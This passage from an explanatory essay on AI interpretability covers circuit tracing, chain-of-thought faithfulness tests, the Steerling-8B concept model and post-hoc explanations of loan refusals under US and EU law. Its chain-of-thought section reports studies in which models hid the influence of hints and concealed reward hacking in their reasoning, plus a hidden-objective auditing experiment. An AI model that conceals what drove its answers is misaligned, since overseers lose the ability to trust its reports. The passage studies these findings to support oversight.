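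In 2025, Anthropic published some of the best results, using a method called circuit tracing. Its researchers replaced part of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation built from sparse directions, and traced which directions activated which others. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, directions for Texas became active as an intermediate step to the answer, Austin. The researchers then swapped in the directions for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers used the explanation to predict the effect of a change and then made the change. They reported, however, that tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

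In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the parameters and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the hidden states, so methods for reading the internals account for only part of their success.

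Many different circuits in the same network can pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time when run alone.

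They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activity. They found about 536 valid interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two possible algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the steps of each. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

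Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. But training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is both much larger than these networks and trained on far more tasks, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but think anyone who believes the problem disappears at larger scales should have to show it.

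A stricter test may easily rule out some of the 85 circuits. A group of neurons that computes exclusive-or when run alone isn't necessarily what produces the answer in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring researchers to justify leaving out the rest of the network.

They also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly separates an explanation's utility, meaning whether it helps people do what they want to do, from its faithfulness. The pragmatic reply is reasonable for a developer who wants to stop a model from making some mistake, because any circuit that lets her do so is good enough. It's less helpful to an auditor asking whether the lender's model relied on the writer's sex. If two circuits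 pass the same tests and only one of them involves sex, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model relied on it.

### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Anyone can read it without access to the model's internals. It is also more plausibly an explanation than a letter drafted by a separate text generator, because the model computes each new token from the ones before it, including its own reasoning. But the answer can also depend on information in the hidden states that never appears in the text.

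Asking a model afterwards how it got an answer is even less reliable. Using circuit tracing, researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

To test written reasoning, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions that influence. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended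 to be longer than faithful reasoning, so detailed reasoning can still be unfaithful. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged being swayed by a hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and developer predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was 53.9% when the hint was a user's opinion.

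These numbers depend partly on how researchers classify the reasoning. Young found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss.

Young also searched for keywords about the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their outputs. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. A text can also mention a hint without stating that it changed the answer. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

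The best defence of written reasoning is Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text could describe everything that happened in a large network, so leaving out one influence doesn't make the rest false.

In their own hint tests on three small models, the reasoning failed at least 80% of the time. They then ran two other tests on the failures. The first replaced the entire reasoning text with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would mean the text had mattered. The second used extra training to make the model forget one step of the reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the failures passed the first test. For one of the three models, at least half of the cases they could test passed the second.

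They also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. For each question, they sampled many reasoning texts and counted a success if at least one out of k mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model's success rate was close to 90% with k = 16. If every text had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the success rate would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but someone who read a single text would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For hints placed in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples barely raised the success rate.

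Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer partly through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to produce arguments for A. Those arguments may then cause the answer, but the reader never learns why the model produced them. If the lender's model did the same because an applicant was a woman, the text would leave out what an auditor would care about most.

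Written reasoning can still help catch problems. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can reveal unsafe behaviour without matching the model's computation exactly. A monitor who reads a plan to cheat on a task has learned something important, though she learns much less from finding nothing suspicious.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. In 2020 Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that base their predictions on human-readable concepts. For the lender's letters, the concepts might be "lost a job", "was ill" and "disputes the debt". One part of the model estimates from the letter how far each concept applies, and a second part calculates the risk from those estimates alone. If the second part is a weighted sum, a loan officer can see what each concept contributed.

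For each past letter, the training data must record whether the person repaid and which labels apply. Training penalises the model for errors in either. Someone has to choose the labels and apply them, and the prediction can't use anything the list of labels leaves out.

The variables can also contain more information than their labels suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose that "lost a job" should be 1 for everyone who lost a job, but the model learns to return 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The second part of the model can use that difference to treat the sexes differently. The loan officer sees only a slightly different value for "lost a job". She could predict exactly how changing the value would change the risk and still be wrong about what it represents. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would remove most of the extra information, but also discard the model's uncertainty about whether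 the person really lost a job.

### Steerling-8B

In August 2026 Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model with a version of the concept bottleneck. It needed far more labels than earlier concept bottlenecks, so the company had a language model tag 44 million passages, which produced about 500 million tags. The company grouped and merged these into more than 33,000 named concepts, then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus of more than a trillion tokens.

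Steerling also has about three times as many unnamed concepts, which it learns for itself, because no fixed list could cover everything in ordinary text. The concept layer sits just before the output and splits the final hidden state into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The last step of a language model is linear, so each token's logit splits the same way. For one possible next word, the named concepts might add 4, the unnamed ones 3 and the residual 1, for a logit of 8. Later changes to the design let at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at once. That is far fewer than 130,000, but still many more than the seven or so things Rudin thinks people can handle.

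Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

| Condition | Requirement | Steerling-8B's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept is part of the computation that produces the output | The concept layer comes just before the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the concept | Each concept adds directly to the logit |
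| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of change | The model trains on text with missing words, so removing a word is nothing new |
| Interpretation | The label correctly describes the concept | Labelled passages teach the model the named concepts |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Training discourages reliance on the residual |

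These requirements are sensible, and the validity condition addresses a weakness of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods need a baseline to stand in for a missing word, and an ordinary language model has no natural one. Steerling is trained to fill in blanks, so blanks are a normal input for it.

Some of the guarantees are weaker than they look. The three parts always add up exactly, but only because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so they would add up even with a random list of concepts. To make the split meaningful, Guide Labs randomly drops parts of the residual during training, which makes the model rely more on its concepts for its predictions.

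The company tried removing the residual from a smaller model, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts, but the loss of capability was too large. Steerling keeps the residual and so avoids that loss, but this leaves some of the prediction unexplained.

Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for 87.6% of the output of the base model, which is the version before it learns to follow instructions. The formula is

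(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

which counts unnamed concepts as explained. A model could score 87.6% while using its named concepts very little. The formula also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 10 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the score is 95%, although the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2.

The attributions for input words have a different problem. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the logit when a blank replaces it, but the software estimates importance with Integrated Gradients. The two can differ, as they did for the refused applicant's utilization. Integrated Gradients also evaluates the network at points halfway between a blank and a word, which training on blanks and whole words doesn't cover. Blanking out the word and running the model again would be simpler.

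There is some evidence about whether the named concepts do what their labels suggest. A language model rated how well each label matched the words its concept promotes most, and the base model's average was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs also tried to steer the model by strengthening one concept at a time. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how much they were strengthened, even though the concept layer had been present throughout training. Steering improved only after Guide Labs added special training.

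Steering then scored 1.148 out of 2 on a combined measure of how well the text expressed the concept and how well it read. Putting the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 with the earlier version of the model. Steering is therefore not yet an obvious improvement on prompting, although it confirms that many of the concepts can influence the text.

### Accuracy and scale

Guide Labs' most interesting claim is that interpretability doesn't become a greater burden as models grow. It trained conventional and interpretable versions of two kinds of language model, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the concept layer shifted the relationship between performance and scale by a small, fixed amount. The layer makes up 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling, and would make up less than 1% of a model as large as those that leading companies train.

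Their measures of interpretability also improved with more computing power. These included how accurately the model detected concepts and how much of the output went through the concept layer. This is encouraging, but the estimates are rough. Computing power explained between 49% and 75% of the variation in the four measures. From the smaller models, the researchers predicted that concepts would account for 91.5% of Steerling's output and that its ordinary prediction error would be 2.61. The actual figures were 87.6% and 2.72.

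Guide Labs says that Steerling's average score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This holds for the base model when compared with the average of its peers.

| Model | Average score, base model | Average score, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
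| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The two columns use different sets of tests. In the first, Steerling scores about 11% below the average of the other six models and 23% below the best. In the second, it scores about 26% below the average of the other five. The second column is closer to how people use these models, since most people want a model that follows instructions.

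Neither column isolates the performance lost to interpretability, because Steerling also had less computing power and different training data. With as much computing power as LLaMA3, it might have done much better. The paired models in the scaling experiments are a fairer comparison, but they were much smaller than Steerling.

### What is still opaque

Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand all of Steerling. The concept layer can show that "financial hardship" raised the logit of a particular word. It doesn't show how the network below, with about 96% of the parameters, classified the text as being about financial hardship. Similarly, if the lender's points formula took its inputs from a black box, the loan officer could check the addition but would have to trust the inputs.

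OpenAI worked on that lower part in 2025 by training weight-sparse transformers, small language models in which nearly all the parameters are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes its role easier to follow. The researchers removed everything the model didn't need for a given task and studied the remaining circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

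One circuit determines whether to close a Python string with a single or double quotation mark. It detects the opening mark, records which kind it is, and copies that kind to the end. The researchers showed that the circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and that the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This test is stricter than the one 85 circuits passed in the exclusive-or network.

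Here people can follow the computation itself, so these models are much closer than Steerling to what Rudin means by an interpretable model. But the tasks are very simple, and OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. Steerling handles a much wider range of text, but only its last step is readable.

Both are far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Steerling's peers are small models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Leading models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and Guide Labs stopped before that stage. Reinforcement learning could make leakage worse, because it rewards a model for results and not for keeping its concepts true to their labels. Guide Labs thinks an interpretable frontier model is feasible, and its scaling results are a reason to try, but they come from models too small to show whether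 it is.

Rudin's premise that interpretable models of comparable accuracy are available is therefore not yet true for language. But the lender may not need an interpretable model to read its letters. An ordinary language model could extract a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the applicant lost a job, and a loan officer could check them against the letter before they go into a points formula. The language model would still be a black box, but Rudin and her colleagues make an exception for tasks where a person can check the output.

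## Can post-hoc explanations supply the reasons for a refused loan?

Since 1976, Congress has required American lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. The rule also applies to lenders that use neural networks to assess applications. Refused loans are a good practical test of post-hoc explanations because the law already sets a standard for them to meet.

### The refusal notice

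The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender that refuses an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit must also send the applicant a written statement of the specific reasons, called an adverse action notice, or explain how to get one. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state its "principal reason(s)". It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

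The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, says in its official interpretation that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car (the CFPB's example), just because the applicant wouldn't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

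Congress had two main purposes in requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. A notice that gives plausible reasons but not the actual ones serves neither purpose.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB applied these rules to black boxes. It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote added that because post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This rule is milder than the ban Rudin suggested, since the CFPB would have accepted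 any model whose reasons the lender could verify.

In September 2023, the CFPB issued a second circular, 2023-03, warning lenders not to settle for the closest match in the checklist of common reasons on its sample form. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't an adequate reason, even if the lender thinks the profession matters because of what it pays. If a lender cuts a customer's credit line because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods.

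### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It explained in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and that reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement anyway. It did not single out either circular as a misreading of the law, and it called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

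The circulars were never binding, and the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which are still in force. So a lender that uses a neural network owes its applicants the same reasons as before, but the CFPB is less likely to check them. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce the law. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

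The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removed the "effects test", which had let people challenge a neutral-looking policy that harmed one group more than others without a legitimate justification. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the amended rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on deliberately treating groups differently.

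A court may strike down the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case.

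Removing the effects test makes the stated reasons more important. Under the test, women could challenge a network that approved far fewer of them without knowing why it did so. Now, under this Act, they have to show that the lender treated them differently because of their sex, and the notice is one of the few pieces of evidence they receive. (The Supreme Court has separately allowed claims based on unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act.)

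But an accurate notice can fail to reveal discrimination. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). An applicant who is correctly told that she was refused for a short rental history still can't tell whether that history stands in for her race. The same month, the campaign group Better Markets complained that another regulator's AI guidance for banks ignored the fair-lending risks of refusals without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

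### How a bank turns Shapley values into reasons

Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for writing these notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, use the single-baseline version of the Shapley value, which they call B-Shap:

1. Choose a profile that the lender would approve as the reference.
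2. Put closely related features into groups, such as all the measures of late payment.
3. Treat each group as a single feature and calculate its Shapley value for the log-odds of default.
4. Give the groups with the largest values as the principal reasons.

The test used simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers, designed to resemble credit-bureau data. The model was a neural network, and the imaginary lender refused anyone with a default risk above 25%. The reference profile had the 75th-percentile value of each feature and a risk of 1.6%.

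One refused applicant had a risk of 85.8%. When Nair and colleagues kept all ten features separate, accounts 30 days late made up 31.3% of the gap between him and the reference, the amount past due 28.9%, the age of his credit 26.5% and accounts 60 days late 16.6%. Small negative contributions from other features bring the total back to 100%. A notice listing four reasons would have mentioned late payment three times. After grouping, late payment accounted for 75.7% and credit age for 30.2%, which is easier to explain to him. Grouping also avoids scoring some impossible applicants, such as one with several overdue accounts and nothing past due.

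The disadvantage of grouping features is that the reasons become vaguer. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group of credit-card features. If the group has a large Shapley value, the problem could be high utilization, a high balance or a low limit, and the lender still has to decide which to name. "Credit cards" would probably be no more acceptable as a reason than "purchasing history". A group's value also doesn't generally equal the sum of its features' separate values. The difference was small in the Wells Fargo example, where the three late-payment features account for 76.8% of the gap when added separately and 75.7% as a group.

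B-Shap addresses part of the CFPB's concern about approximations. It runs the model itself rather than a surrogate, and with five groups of features it needs only 32 runs per applicant, so the lender can compute exact values, though only for the chosen reference.

### The reference applicant

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. They say lenders commonly pick a profile with values near the best possible, but they think something like the median is more reasonable. The lender could also use the approvable profile closest to the applicant, or the closest one she could reach by changing only what she can control. They worry that a different reference for each applicant would be hard to explain to customers.

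Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, a lender can identify the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average of all applicants. It may also use other methods.

The choice of reference can completely change the notice. Suppose a lender's formula adds 4 points for a short history and high utilization together, 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for several inquiries, and the refused applicant has all four problems. Each reference in the table is a profile the lender would approve.

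| Problems the reference applicant has | Reference's default risk | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries | Top reasons on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 12% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | History, utilization |
| Utilization, delinquency and inquiries | 12% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | History |

Everyone this lender narrowly approves has a delinquency and several inquiries, so those two problems distinguish the refused applicant from a perfect borrower but not from those narrowly approved. The lender could send her either notice without misstating its formula, even though the two notices have no reason in common.

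Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approved it, and one of its purposes is to show the applicant where she fell short. This seems right, and the example supports it, because history and utilization are the two problems where fixing just one would get her the loan.

A notice based on the perfect borrower could also hide an error. If a credit bureau had misreported the applicant's utilization, a notice about delinquency and inquiries would give her no reason to check it. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. Customers could then find and correct such an error without an explanation of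 the model.

### Tests on lending models

FinRegLab, an American research organisation, tested explanation tools on this task with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). They applied commercial and open-source tools to models that predicted credit-card default, ranging from logistic regressions to boosted trees and neural networks. They checked whether the features a tool named mattered by changing them and comparing the effect on predicted risk with the effect of changing other features.

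Some tools gave accurate reasons for refusals, even for the complex models, which counts against the view that a black box makes this impossible. But quality varied between tools, and none was best for every purpose. The tools were less good at showing refused applicants how to get approved, since changing a few of the named features often wasn't enough.

A lender might fairly reply that Regulation B doesn't require it to tell applicants how to get approved. The test is also limited. In the example above, all four problems raise the applicant's risk, so a tool could name any two of them and do better than picking at random from the many features in a real credit file. The lender would still have to decide which two were the principal reasons.

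### The right to an explanation in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this phrase means. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts the case. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

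The Court held that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or describing every computational step isn't enough. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company says the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

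That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. A lender can produce one for a neural network, so the Court did not rule out black boxes. But a few counterfactuals may not show an applicant how the lender used the rest of her data.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring of individuals, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027. The postponement also covers the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so lenders could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before then.

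### When the lender and the applicant want different things

An engineer who uses SHAP to debug a model wants the right answer. A lender writing to someone it has refused may mainly want to avoid a complaint. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues built an argument on this difference in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022):

1. Many explanation methods are available, each with its own settings, and they can give different explanations of the same decision.
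2. For a complex model, there is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare them with.
3. The lender chooses the method and settings, so it can choose among the explanations.
4. The applicant can't check the choice without access to the model. An examiner who has that access can test the model directly and doesn't need the lender's explanation.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for the legal purpose of letting people contest decisions made about them. The argument holds even if lenders report only correct numbers. In the table above, a lender that preferred not to discuss credit history could avoid it by choosing the perfect borrower as its reference.

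Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, reach a similar conclusion about EU discrimination cases. In these cases, a claimant must first present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show that there was none. Vale and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods are useful in many cases but can't guarantee their findings well enough to be the sole safeguard. They also think the law is inadequate for algorithmic decisions.

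Lenders can reasonably reply that American law requires a few principal reasons, not a full account of the model, and doesn't prescribe a method for finding them. Nair and colleagues say their explanations were straightforward even though the model was complex. A lender could also commit to its method, groups and reference before seeing any applications, and let regulators inspect them. It would then have much less freedom to pick a convenient reason for a particular person. Regulators could even set the reference themselves.

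This would meet most of Bordt and colleagues' third point but only part of the fourth. Applicants would have to trust the regulator to check, and the CFPB has said it is reducing enforcement. A lender could also choose a method in advance because it tends to produce uncontroversial reasons.

The Wells Fargo researchers, who defend some black boxes, say that lending models should be constrained so that predicted risk never falls when, for example, someone misses more payments. Without that constraint, they say, explanations of the model won't be reasonable. Their constrained network was slightly more accurate on new cases than an unconstrained one, with an area under the curve of 0.797 against 0.787. The difference is small and the data were simulated, but the result suggests that lenders can rule out some inexplicable refusals without losing much accuracy.

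### What a scorecard would change

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a scorecard that always adds 2 points for a short history, 2 for high utilization, 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for several inquiries. Because the scorecard only adds, there is no joint penalty to divide, and a feature's contribution is the difference between the applicant's points and the reference's. Correcting a problem removes the same number of points whatever else is in the applicant's file. With the same starting score and cut-off as before, an applicant with all four problems could work out from the card that correcting any two of them would get her the loan but correcting only one wouldn't.

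Even with a scorecard, the principal reasons for a refusal depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with a perfect borrower, the largest contributions to her lower score are delinquency and inquiries. Compared with someone whom the lender narrowly approved despite those two problems, they are history and utilization. The lender still has to choose a reference, but anyone with the scorecard can see how that choice changes the notice and calculate the alternatives.

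Nair and colleagues object to many scorecards. Lenders often sort a feature into bands and give each band its own points, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of a boundary can get different decisions. They think nobody could justify this to the applicants, and they make the same complaint about models built from decision trees. The complaint is reasonable, but it is more about whether the rule makes sense than whether the lender can state it. A lender can tell an applicant exactly which boundary she missed and by how much. It could also replace the bands with smooth curves, which are just as easy to print.

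Regulation B doesn't require a lender to publish its scorecard. If the lender keeps it secret, the applicant can't check the reasons she is given, just as she couldn't with a neural network. A bank examiner could check them by adding up the points on the scorecard.

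## Would removing opacity remove the harm?

If a lender replaces its neural network with a published scorecard, every applicant can check how a refusal was calculated, but the lender may still treat just as many people badly. Several philosophers reject the first premise of the complaint about black boxes, that opacity causes the serious harms.

### Testing without understanding

The ethicist London argues from the history of medicine that careful testing matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody is sure why it helps.

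Doctors have also done harm by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

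London therefore wants regulators to treat a model much like a drug, limiting it to specific tasks for which developers have shown that it works through tests on varied datasets and trials against standard care. An opaque model could meet this standard. He also thinks interpretability can do harm, because a doctor who can read a model's associations may mistake them for causes and act on them.

This is a persuasive case for testing, but a lender with good accuracy figures has not met London's standard. Those figures measure how well the model's predictions match what earlier borrowers did, while a drug trial measures what happens to patients.

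Even a proper trial can miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose a quirk in the training data makes a model dangerously wrong about a type of patient who makes up one in 1,000 patients. A trial of 2,000 patients has a 14% chance (0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of including nobody of that type. If it includes two or three, their bad outcomes will probably look like ordinary errors. A doctor who reads the model's rules might notice the quirk straight away. Nautilus recounts how researchers did this when readable rules showed that a pneumonia model treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk.

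Test results can also go out of date. The outcome in FICO's data covers 24 months, so a lender may need two years to learn the full effect of a change in the economy. Someone reading a points formula can consider whether each factor is still likely to predict repayment before the defaults occur, though she may guess wrong. Grote raises a similar concern about medicine, where he considers opacity a problem to the extent that it might stop a model from working in new settings or stop doctors and machines from making good decisions together.

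London's argument is also weaker outside medicine. He says that demands for explanation are unwarranted where people know little about the underlying causes, which is true of much of medicine but not of every decision by lenders or courts. A patient and her doctor also usually want the same thing, whereas a loan applicant may want to dispute a refusal, and a model's high overall accuracy doesn't help her if she believes it was wrong in her case.

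### When is reliability enough?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn a similar view into a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. More formally, a reliable system's next results must be more likely to be trustworthy than if its earlier successes had come from an unreliable process by luck.

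Their example is an imaginary model that calculates chemotherapy doses. A doctor who can't follow the calculation may still be justified in trusting the dose, given enough evidence of four kinds:

- verification and validation, which compare the model's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is just an artefact of the way someone built the model
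- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that transparency can't solve the problem of opacity. Suppose a second program, P, shows how the dose model works with a heat map or a decision tree. The doctor has no good reason to believe the display unless she knows that P represents the model correctly. But she can't follow P either, so she has only exchanged one opaque program for another.

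This is a strong objection to LIME and SHAP, and Rudin could accept most of it. But the objection doesn't apply to an intrinsically interpretable model, which needs no P. A doctor who adds up the six lines of the seizure score 2HELPS2B is following the model itself. Durán and Jongsma mention replacing black boxes with interpretable models, but mostly dismiss the idea by asking whether it would defeat the purpose of having AI. The benchmarks suggest that it usually wouldn't for tabular data, since the best interpretable models perform nearly as well as boosted trees. The question is harder to dismiss for images and text.

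Durán and Jongsma's theory would also be demanding for hospitals to apply. They note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital therefore can't rely only on a system's track record at another hospital.

Durán and Jongsma don't think that trusting a result is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a model finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of developing sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and the prediction can't show which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma want doctors to make that decision with patients' values in mind. They see no reason why opacity should excuse doctors from responsibility, since doctors already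 answer for their use of MRI scanners that they couldn't fully explain.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. One reason is that a doctor can know something the model doesn't. Suppose she learns that the laboratory mixed up one of her patient's blood samples. To decide whether to ignore the recommended dose, she needs to know how much it depended on that sample. If she had the right result, she could enter it and run the model again. Without it, she can learn very little from the model's general reliability, whereas a points formula would show her how many points were in doubt.

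### Interpretability as a means

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* argues that people want interpretable models to achieve other goals, such as preventing discrimination, and should pursue those goals directly. Interpretability is only one way to reach them, and she sees no reason to assume it is the best.

Krishnan also thinks the word is too vague to be a requirement. A demand for an "understandable" model could mean that people should understand its prediction, its inner workings, or the justification for its prediction. Someone who explained an answer by describing how their neurons fired would give its cause but no reason to accept it. She thinks describing the path through a neural network has the same defect. She doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

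The evidence on discrimination largely supports her, since Amsterdam and ProPublica both found unequal error rates without an explanation of the model. Her point about neurons is also a fair warning against expecting a circuit diagram of a language model to justify its answers. It applies less to a points formula, because its terms are things like late payments, which a loan officer might give as reasons anyway.

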